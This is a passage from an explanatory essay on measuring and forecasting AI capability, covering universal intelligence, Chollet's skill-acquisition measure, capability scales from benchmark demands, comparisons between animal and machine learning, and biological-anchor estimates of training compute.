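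Nobody would choose such a language by accident, and Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a language natural. Markus Müller tried to define this mathematically in 2010 but failed. We could insist on a short translator between the chosen language and a standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Universal intelligence therefore avoids a human standard but is not neutral, because the choice of language sets the weights, much as a person's judgment did when the nutcracker and the scrub jay were placed on one scale.

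Another problem with the measure is that no general method can compute K. To find K, we need to know that no shorter program produces the same result, but some shorter programs may still be running, and we can't always tell whether they will ever finish. Finding a short program therefore only puts an upper limit on K. A practical test also has to use a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward.

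### Skill relative to preparation

An agent can also get a high universal intelligence score without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could store AIXI's actions for a long opening stretch in a table and replay them. Because their version of the measure gives little weight to later rewards, the program would score almost as well as AIXI. Many people would hesitate to call such a program intelligent, though the table would be impossibly large in practice.

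François Chollet's definition deals with this case directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, taking account of what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. For one task, the core of his formula is roughly:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

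Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs both reach a skill of 0.8 at a game with a difficulty of 0.5. The first began with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge and needed 0.3 units of experience, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second began with 0.6 and needed 1.0, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.6 + 1.0) = 0.25. The first scores higher because it reached the same skill with much less knowledge and experience. The table of stored actions would score badly because it had nearly all of its skill from the start.

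These quantities are hard to measure in a language model. An evaluator might count everything the model learned from the internet as prior knowledge or as experience. The formula adds the two together, so this choice may not matter much. The main problem is estimating the amount, because only information that helps with the task should count. For a new card game, that might include the rules of similar games, advice on bluffing and a good deal of arithmetic, scattered through trillions of tokens. Difficulty is uncertain too, because outsiders usually can't check how closely a task resembles the training data.

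Exact calculation would be impossible even with the full training data. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that the formal version relies on algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that K comes from. Calculating it therefore involves the same problem of finding shortest programs.

An experiment can still use part of the idea by giving two systems the same examples of a new task and comparing how quickly they improve. This controls for recent experience but not for earlier knowledge, which is why Chollet based ARC on core knowledge. His definition can apply to any system, but he holds that researchers should benchmark general AI against human intelligence, with both having similar prior knowledge.

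*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. An experienced doctor may learn new techniques more slowly than her students and still be much better at diagnosing patients. Chollet would call her advantage skill rather than intelligence. The distinction is reasonable, but a hospital choosing a diagnostic system would care mainly about skill.

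### Inferring abilities from Animal-AI results

Neither formula can predict which questions a particular system will get right. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has spent years on an approach that might make such predictions possible. He wants evaluators to estimate a system's abilities in units that don't depend on the particular test, using dimensions that make sense for people, animals and machines. With Karina Vold, he proposed 14 general capabilities in 2019, drawing on human psychology, comparative cognition and AI.

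Item response theory, a method from psychology, uses many people's answers to estimate the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each person. Adding new test takers can change the estimates for everyone else. This is a small problem with people, who don't change much from one year to the next, but a bigger one with AI, because developers keep releasing stronger models. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues therefore try to estimate each system's abilities from its own results.

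Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, used performance across different tasks to infer the capabilities of 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition. An agent that fails to reach a small, distant ball may have trouble seeing small things or travelling far, and that failure alone doesn't show which. If it reaches large, distant balls but misses small ones nearby, the trouble is probably with its sight.

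The researchers built this reasoning into a statistical model of two abilities, navigation and vision. An agent's chance of navigating successfully rises with its navigation ability and is lower when the ball is further away or behind the agent. Its chance of seeing the ball rises with its visual ability and falls as the ball gets smaller. The model multiplies the two chances because the agent must do both to succeed. If an agent navigates well enough 90% of the time but sees well enough only 20% of the time, it succeeds about 18% of the time, and better navigation could raise that to at most 20%. The model also allows for unexplained noise and a preference for left or right.

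Bayesian inference then uses this model to estimate each agent's abilities from its results. The calculation starts with a wide range of plausible ability levels and gives more weight to the combinations that would have made the agent's actual successes and failures likely. With 69 tasks per agent, this produces an estimate of each ability and its uncertainty. The estimates for both abilities were near zero for the weakest agents and near the maximum for the strongest. Some agents in between were noticeably stronger in one ability than the other, which an average score would have hidden.

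The competition's winner, Trrrrr, passed 99% of these 69 tasks and came out near the maximum on both abilities. It was also one of the agents that ran into a transparent wall and kept pushing. These results are consistent because the tasks tested simple approaches to a reward, and the model had no term for getting round an obstacle. "Navigation ability" in this profile means the ability to reach a ball at a given distance and direction, and reading more into the label will lead to bad predictions.

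### Rating what a question demands

Questions for language models have no obvious units of measurement, unlike distance and size in an arena. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics to supply such units. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5+", with three example questions for each level.

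OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, reasoning about each question under each rubric before giving a whole number. Five of the researchers rated a sample of the questions and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as their designers would, though not that the rubrics divide up abilities in the best way.

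The ratings revealed problems with some benchmarks before anyone tested a model. One set of civil service questions was supposed to measure logical reasoning but also made considerable demands on many other abilities, so a low score could have several causes. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of demands that they could not distinguish moderate from high ability.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plotted how often it succeeded at each level. At each level they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a hard logic problem would not count as a failure of chemistry. They then fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses, with demand d in place of human time and ability a in place of the time horizon:

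P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(a − d)))

The natural science curve for Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, reached 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability level is 4.3. If the steepness b were 1.5, an invented figure, the model would succeed on 88% of questions at level 3, 61% at level 4 and 26% at level 5.

An ability level is more stable than an average score when the mix of questions changes. Llama answered about 62% of these science questions correctly. If an examiner added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, Llama's average would fall below 40%, although the model itself had not changed. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

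### Predicting an unseen question

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the abilities are comprehension, logic, science and spatial reasoning. The question needs logic at level 4 and the model has only level 2, so with the invented steepness above, its chance of meeting that demand is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. We should predict that the model will fail because of the logic, even though its average ability (2.25) is higher than the question's average demand (1.25). We can test this explanation with an easier version of the question that needs the same science but only level 1 logic, which the model should have a much better chance of answering correctly.

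For their main predictions, the researchers used a more flexible method than this comparison. For each of 15 models, they trained a statistical program called a random forest on the 18 demand ratings and a 19th number, which rated how hard the answer was to guess. They compared the random forests with two programs that worked from the text of the question. One was a small Llama model trained to predict success, and the other used averaged numerical representations of the words.

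The table gives AUROC. If we pick one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.50. The figures are averages over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
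| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but did better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also fairly accurate, with predicted and actual success rates on new benchmarks differing by about four percentage points on average. Someone could use such predictions to choose which of several models should handle a question, or to estimate results on a large batch of questions. But with an AUROC of 0.75, the ratings still rank a question the model gets wrong above one it gets right a quarter of the time, which is too often for deciding whether to trust one important answer.

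GPT-4o's ratings predicted its own results better than those of the other 14 models. This is probably because GPT-4o was more predictable, not because it rated as demanding whatever it found hard itself, since the two programs that never saw the ratings also predicted its results best.

More seriously, the random forest's success is only indirect evidence for the ability profiles. The forest can use any pattern in the ratings, and Zhou and colleagues expected familiarity, length and ease of guessing to explain an important part of the predictability. Some of the accuracy may therefore have little to do with reasoning or knowledge.

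Predictions also got worse for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers partly attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still did well at level 5. They propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so many of their abilities would probably exceed the present scales. All 20 benchmarks consist of text questions with answers that a program can check, so even the new ones are very different from everyday work.

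### Whether the scales escape the human standard

Ability levels on these scales are defined relative to people, although a model's level does not depend on how other models score. For the knowledge scales, Zhou and colleagues thought of the levels as roughly primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using statistics on how many people reach each stage, they estimated that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question at a given level, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They then extended this rule of thumb to the other scales so that a given level would be comparable across abilities.

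The rule does not always fit the rubrics. In a well-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for modelling minds. By the rule, only one person in a thousand would answer a level 4 question correctly, but most five-year-olds get this one right. The example is only an illustration, but GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate the questions, and nobody checked its ratings by giving each question to thousands of people. Comparisons between a model's social and scientific abilities are therefore less reliable than comparisons between two models on one scale.

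Even a perfectly calibrated scale would measure how rare a skill is among people, which can differ from how hard the skill is for a machine. Very few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but a cheap calculator does it instantly. The scales may work as well as they do partly because language models learn from human writing.

The idea of a demand has a similar problem. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which extends the method from what models can do to what they tend to do, describes demands as requirements that any fully competent solver must meet. But a solver with a different method may have different requirements. The network that added numbers by turning them into angles did not need to carry a digit, and a program that finds a maze's exit on a map does not need to remember landmarks. A rating based on the usual human method could overestimate the difficulty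 for one system and underestimate it for another.

Zhou and colleagues considered building a set of abilities from the behaviour of machines instead, but decided against it because the population of machines is too arbitrary and changes too quickly. This is a good reason, since categories that fitted the models of 2023 might not fit those of 2026.

Burden and colleagues came closer to avoiding the human standard because their scales used a ball's distance and size. People still chose which abilities to include, but an agent's navigation level did not depend on how well humans perform. This approach works where difficulty has a physical measure. It might extend to the number of objects a system can remember or the number of steps in a proof, but nobody has a comparable unit for the difficulty of a legal argument.

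Evaluators could also choose what to measure based on the work a system does. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) object that "human-level" performance assumes a single dimension, and they recommend profiles suited to each system's domain, modeled on research on animals. Crows live among other crows and octopuses live mostly alone, so a fair assessment of what each notices has to use different information. Evaluators could likewise judge a group of delivery robots by how well it responds to blocked roads and to other robots. However, profiles designed for different work may have few dimensions in common. Meertens and colleagues hope to compare such systems by their general abilities, but someone would again have to decide when responding well to a blocked road and responding well to a confused customer count as the same ability.

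## What animal learning shows about data, bodies and experience

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s. But in 2023 nobody had built an effective robot that could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023). Squirrels, by contrast, can open nuts and leap between branches. Many AI researchers conclude from contrasts like this that animals have something AI systems will need before they can match people. They disagree about whether it is a body, a lifetime of experience, or the structure that evolution built into the brain.

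### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined the senses and movement for up to a billion years, while abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning seems hard because we have not yet mastered it.

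The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks used a similar argument to plan his research. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he dated the first single-celled organisms to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. He concluded that language and reason must be fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive, and that AI researchers should therefore begin with perception and action.

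His robot Allen had three layers of control. The first treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle. The second chose a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third steered towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing directly to movement, and the robot could avoid people without a central description of the room.

Brooks considered another reading of the same history, in which symbols were the breakthrough and AI researchers could start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That was reasonable evidence about how to build a mobile robot in 1990, but neither kind of robot did much reasoning.

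How long evolution took to produce an ability is also a poor measure of how hard it is to build. No animal has evolved wheels, for example, though wheels are easy to make. Reasoning may have appeared late because few animals would have gained much from it.

Moravec's paradox may come largely from the tasks people choose to discuss. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, don't make interesting examples. If we leave them out, the remaining tasks will be easy for one and hard for the other. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes the weaker claim that how hard a task is for people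 is at best a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining the cats in a photograph.

Language models support only part of Moravec's explanation. By 2025 some models, despite having no body, could solve problems at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. This fits his view that reasoning is not intrinsically so difficult, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that reasoning works only because unconscious sensory and motor knowledge supports it. A defender could reply that the models learned from text written by people who had that knowledge, which would mean that a machine can get some of the benefit of a body without having one.

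### The embodied Turing test

Zador and 26 colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an "embodied Turing test" to direct research towards the abilities people share with other animals. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's, while an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes the embodied test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They suggested working up from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates, and comparing each model with detailed recordings of the living species.

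They judged in 2023 that no AI system was close to passing. They also thought that a system that faithfully reproduced one species might be easy to adapt to others, even humans, because animals quickly evolve the skills they need in new environments. But evolution adapts an animal by changing a body and brain that already work together, and an engineer's simulated beaver might be much harder to modify.

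The pass mark also has a weakness. A robot that built better dams than a beaver by a different method would fail, and copying a beaver's useless habits would bring a robot closer to passing. A company that wants dams would do better to measure how well the robot's dams work.

### Cats and squirrels

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2024 that house cats understand the physical world and plan actions in it better than the largest language models. He thinks AI systems need to learn how the world works largely by watching it, as young animals do, and that text leaves out most of what they would learn by watching.

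Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, places more emphasis on acting. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if we understood a squirrel, "we'd be almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language a small veneer on top.

Sutton argues that language models lack a source of knowledge that animals have, which is the results of their own actions. A squirrel jumps, sees whether it lands, and adjusts. A language model learns what a person wrote in a given situation, which doesn't show it what would happen if it acted. In his view, it also doesn't really predict how the world will respond, because it doesn't change when something surprises it. He therefore thinks language models are the wrong foundation, and expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them.

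Patel replied that models do change their approach within a conversation, for instance when their first attempt at a maths problem isn't working. That is a kind of learning, but unlike a squirrel's, it is lost with the context window unless the model keeps notes. Whether notes are enough probably depends on the skill, since it is much easier to write down where the nuts are than how to leap between branches.

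Patel also raised Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this, but considered copying a small addition to trial and error. The bumblebees that learned to pull strings fit his view, because watching drew them to the string and they then learned to pull it by trial and error. It is less clear that what humans add to trial and error is small, since squirrels have learned that way for tens of millions of years without developing mathematics.

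### Zebras and ghosts

A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes or hours of birth. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses this example to dispute the idea that animals learn everything from experience. A foal that began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning agent does, wouldn't be able to run so soon. Karpathy argues that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest is fine-tuning of something already powerful.

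There is good evidence that some animal behaviour is innate. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes two closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice reared by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador also notes that squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, which leaves them little time to learn. Squirrels, Sutton's favourite animal, are therefore not a clear case of learning from scratch.

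Evolution does not make everything innate, because some facts change too quickly. Zador's example is a fruit-eating animal that might inherit a tendency to look for trees but would still have to learn where the local fruit grows. Rats seem to inherit the ability to form a map of their surroundings, which they fill in as they explore.

Karpathy argues that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals. He uses the word for language models, which are imperfect replicas made by training on documents written by people. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, so developers pretrain a network on those documents to give it a useful starting point, and can then improve it with reinforcement learning. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Ghosts might become more like animals over time, or they might stay as different from them as planes are from birds. He still thinks AI researchers can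 usefully take ideas from animals, though with "double digit percent uncertainty".

Karpathy and Sutton agree that animals don't do supervised learning. Animals watch demonstrations, but nobody moves their muscles to show them the correct action. A language model gets the equivalent at every step of pretraining, because the text contains the exact token it should have produced. Sutton considers this a defect, while Karpathy sees it as a practical substitute for the millions of years of evolution that produced the zebra.

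### How much a genome can specify

Dwarkesh Patel objected in a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, that evolution gives an animal a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. The main reason to think so is the size of the genome.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which has 302², or about 90,000, entries. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, easily enough to store the table. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections this way. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times the roughly 10⁹ bits the genome holds. *Lost in translation* gives about 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses and 6 × 10⁹ for the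 genome, a ratio of about 17,000.

The genome can't specify every connection in a human brain, but it can contain rules, and a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size. *Constructive connectomics* argues that treating the brain as an arbitrary table of connections overstates how much information its wiring needs, because real brains grow in regular ways. Comparing the genome's size with the number of connections shows that most of the detail must come from rules, growth and experience, but not how much useful behaviour the rules can contain.

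Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with artificial networks. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. A second, much smaller network represented the genome. It received the labels of two neurons in the first network and predicted the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two in alternation, so that the large network learned connections that worked and the small one learned a compact way to describe them. At 322-fold compression, the small network could generate a large one that scored 94% before any further training. At 1,038-fold compression, the score was 79%.

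A short description can therefore hold a specific skill, as the zebra seems to require. The experiment gave less support to the idea that the bottleneck also helps animals learn quickly. On a harder task with colour photographs, the compressed network started at 76% instead of 10%, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A network that started with the digit network's compressed connections was also slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes. However, compressed early layers from the photograph network did help a network learn to read house numbers. The experiment used the same mathematical method for "evolution" and "learning", and even the larger compression was far short of what a human genome would need.

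Pretraining can pass on far more information than a genome can. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 × 10¹² bits, nearly 200 times the larger estimate for the human genome. That leaves room for many facts as well as general methods. Karpathy accepted much of Patel's objection, but replied that pretraining also builds methods, including the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory, and would like to remove some of the facts and keep the methods. It is fair to say that pretraining partly replaces evolution, though the two don't supply the same things.

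### Words heard and tokens read

People usually argue that AI learns inefficiently by comparing the number of words a model and a child take in. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate from home recordings by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, or between 130,000 and 470,000 times as many as the child hears by age 12.

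The ratio is real, but it compares different achievements. Llama 3 also learned several languages and some law, medicine and programming, which no 12-year-old has done. The gap shrinks when the goal is narrower. The best entry in the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, trained on no more than 100 million words and did about as well on a grammar test as a model trained on trillions. However, it went through its text many times, which a child can't do with speech.

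The ratio also leaves out nearly everything else that reaches a child. LeCun made a rough count in 2024. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres carrying perhaps 10 bytes a second, so two eyes deliver about 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated that a large language model is trained on 10¹³ tokens of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model.

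That number greatly overstates how much new information a child receives, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, and they still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. Their success is evidence that bytes are a poor measure of experience, but not that experience is unimportant, since they can still touch, hear and act.

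An older version of the comparison counted labelled examples. In 2019 Zador mentioned a system trained on more than ten million questions about pictures, each with its answer. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to ask that many. This was a good argument that children don't learn mainly from labelled examples, but it has less force against language models, which train first on unlabelled text.

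None of these counts includes what the child inherited. If evolution supplied part of the child's ability, comparing one childhood with all of a model's training is like comparing one student's last term with another's whole education. But we can't simply add evolution's data to the child's total, because the genome could carry very little of what happened to our ancestors.

### Chicks that saw one object

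Justin Wood and his colleagues avoid some of these problems by controlling what a newborn animal sees and then giving a machine matching input. Chicks are suitable because they can walk soon after hatching and will imprint on an object, following it as they would a mother.

In a 2013 study, Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was an animation on a screen. During their first week, the chicks saw this object turn through a 60° range of views. In the second week, one screen showed the same object from new angles while another showed an unfamiliar object, and Wood measured which one each chick stayed near. The chicks could recognise their object despite large changes in its appearance. They learned this from a week with one object, although their brains were already prepared for seeing.

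Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) then built a virtual copy of the chamber. A simulated agent took pictures as it moved around, and the researchers used these to train vision transformers, which are related to the networks in language models. At this stage the networks had no labels and learned to give similar internal descriptions to pictures taken close together in time, since these usually show the same thing. They could then recognise the object from new views, as the chicks had. The researchers concluded that these networks were no more "data hungry" than newborn chicks.

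The comparison favoured the networks in some ways. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures to read out the networks' answers, while the chicks had to choose a screen without being taught to. A network can also go through the same pictures repeatedly. But the chicks had the advantage of an inherited visual system.

A companion study by Pak and colleagues (2023) tested action as well as vision. Its agents moved around the virtual chamber, learned through a reward for curiosity, and had to approach the right object. Some developed a preference like imprinting, but they tended to recognise the object only from particular views, whereas nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones. Having to act may explain why the two machine studies got different results, but they also trained their networks differently. Giving the moving agents the first study's visual system would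 help to separate these explanations. For now, the chick's visual experience seems to contain enough information for a fairly general network to recognise one object, but turning that information into behaviour remains harder.

### Robots and video

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, is a direct test of his proposal. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict missing parts of each scene. It predicts an abstract description rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. The team then trained it on 62 hours of video from robot arms so that it could also predict the effects of actions. To move a cup, a robot using the model compares the predicted results of many possible plans with a picture of the goal, makes the first move of the best plan, and looks again before choosing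 the next move.

Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new settings. Learning from video therefore transfers to physical action with only a little practice at acting. But a million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and most four-year-olds would do much better at these tasks. More video alone may not close the gap. The child's advantage may come from acting, touch, hands that are better than a gripper, or inherited structure.

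Karpathy's route has had some success too. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. This was the company's own report, and the robots still made mistakes. Their controller, π0.5, starts from a model pretrained on images and text and then trains on robot data. Cleaning a kitchen is close to loading a dishwasher, one of three things Zador said in 2019 that nobody could build a machine to do. The other two were building a nest and stalking prey.

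Both results are from 2025, so robots in late 2026 can do at least this much. The January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology still counted football among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It also described self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers, and warned against assuming that robotics will stay hard. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until its breakthrough around 2012.

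### Whether the animal route is necessary

Brooks called human beings an existence proof that intelligent entities are possible. Animals likewise prove that quick learning and skilled movement are possible. But because animals combine a body, a lifetime of feedback and a very long evolutionary history, their example can't show which of these a machine could do without.

Language models can do a good deal of reasoning in text, so this kind of reasoning evidently does not require a body. The models may still depend on the people who wrote their training text having had bodies. The systems of 2025 have a gap in physical skill, but the success of π0.5 makes it hard to argue that only a machine raised like an animal could close it.

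Sutton's case for learning continually from experience is harder to judge. His supporters can point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without seeing any human games and beat its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world in which a program can play millions of games and always find out who won. A stronger test would compare two robots with the same body and the same amount of practice in ordinary houses, one pretrained on human data and the other starting from scratch. If the robot that started from scratch overtook the other, that would support Sutton's view that human data is a handicap. If it never learned a simple task such as picking up a cup, that would favour Karpathy, though Sutton could fairly ask to try a better learning algorithm before conceding.

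## Brain size, evolution and forecasts of AI capability

In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

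Later forecasters replaced Moravec's number with other estimates, such as the computation in a lifetime of learning or in the whole history of evolution. Each is based on a process that produced intelligence at least once, but it is much harder to know whether a machine would need the same amount of computation.

### Counting neurons

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, so weight is a poor guide to ability. In the 2000s the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a quick way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The elephant brain she and her colleagues examined had 257 billion, but only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Nearly all the others were in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating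 movement.

Neurons are also more densely packed in some animals than in others. Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species in 2016 and found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same weight. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain is several times heavier. This helps explain how a raven can do so much with a brain of about 14 grams.

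Neuron counts are a rough guide to ability among related species but a poor one across distant groups. A raven has roughly a fifth as many of these neurons as a chimpanzee, yet young ravens did about as well as adult apes on many of the tasks that Pika and colleagues gave them. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people.

They are an even worse guide to language models. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about twice the number of neurons in a human brain. But a parameter is usually the strength of a connection between two units, so it is more like a synapse (the junction between two neurons) than a neuron. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly 600 to 6,000 times as many as GPT-3 had parameters. Even this comparison is loose, because synapses keep changing as the brain works, while a model's parameters are normally fixed when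 it is in use. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, likened parameters to synapses and concluded that the AI models of that year should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. Ranking bees, mice and AI models on a single scale hides differences in what each can do. GPT-3, for example, could write a passable paragraph, which no mouse can do, but it couldn't find food or escape from predators.

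### A lifetime of computation

Ajeya Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says she treats the brain as a "proof of concept". If a certain amount of computation produced a human mind, a similar amount might produce a comparable machine.

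Her simplest calculation covers one brain growing up. She estimated that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, where one FLOP is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 500 times the lifetime figure, yet Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough on its own to produce a system that does. However, the factor of 500 is very uncertain. It would be 50,000 with Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed and 25 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶.

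Grok 4 does not refute what Cotra called the lifetime hypothesis, because she never expected 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough. She multiplied that figure by about 1,000, which gave a median of 10²⁷, because babies may inherit a good deal that helps them learn and human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then gave less weight to some of the lower amounts in her range, since companies could already have afforded them and had produced nothing transformative. This raised the median to about 10²⁸, 20 times Grok 4's total. She gave the hypothesis only a 5% chance of being right.

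But Cotra's figures assumed the algorithms of 2020, and developers have since found more efficient ones. If efficiency tripled every year, as later measurements suggest, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms (5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵), ten times the higher median. This is some evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it, because Cotra thought that much more compute might be necessary.

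### From seconds of feedback to all of evolution

Cotra gave most of her weight to three other hypotheses, which use the brain only to set the model's size. She assumed a neural network that does ten times as much computation per second as a brain, then used measurements of existing networks to estimate how much computation its training would need. The estimate depends on the horizon, which is roughly how long the model must run before its performance can be scored. Training on examples that each take a year instead of half a minute needs about a million times as much computation.

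| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large network, with feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large network, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
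| Long horizon | Large network, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

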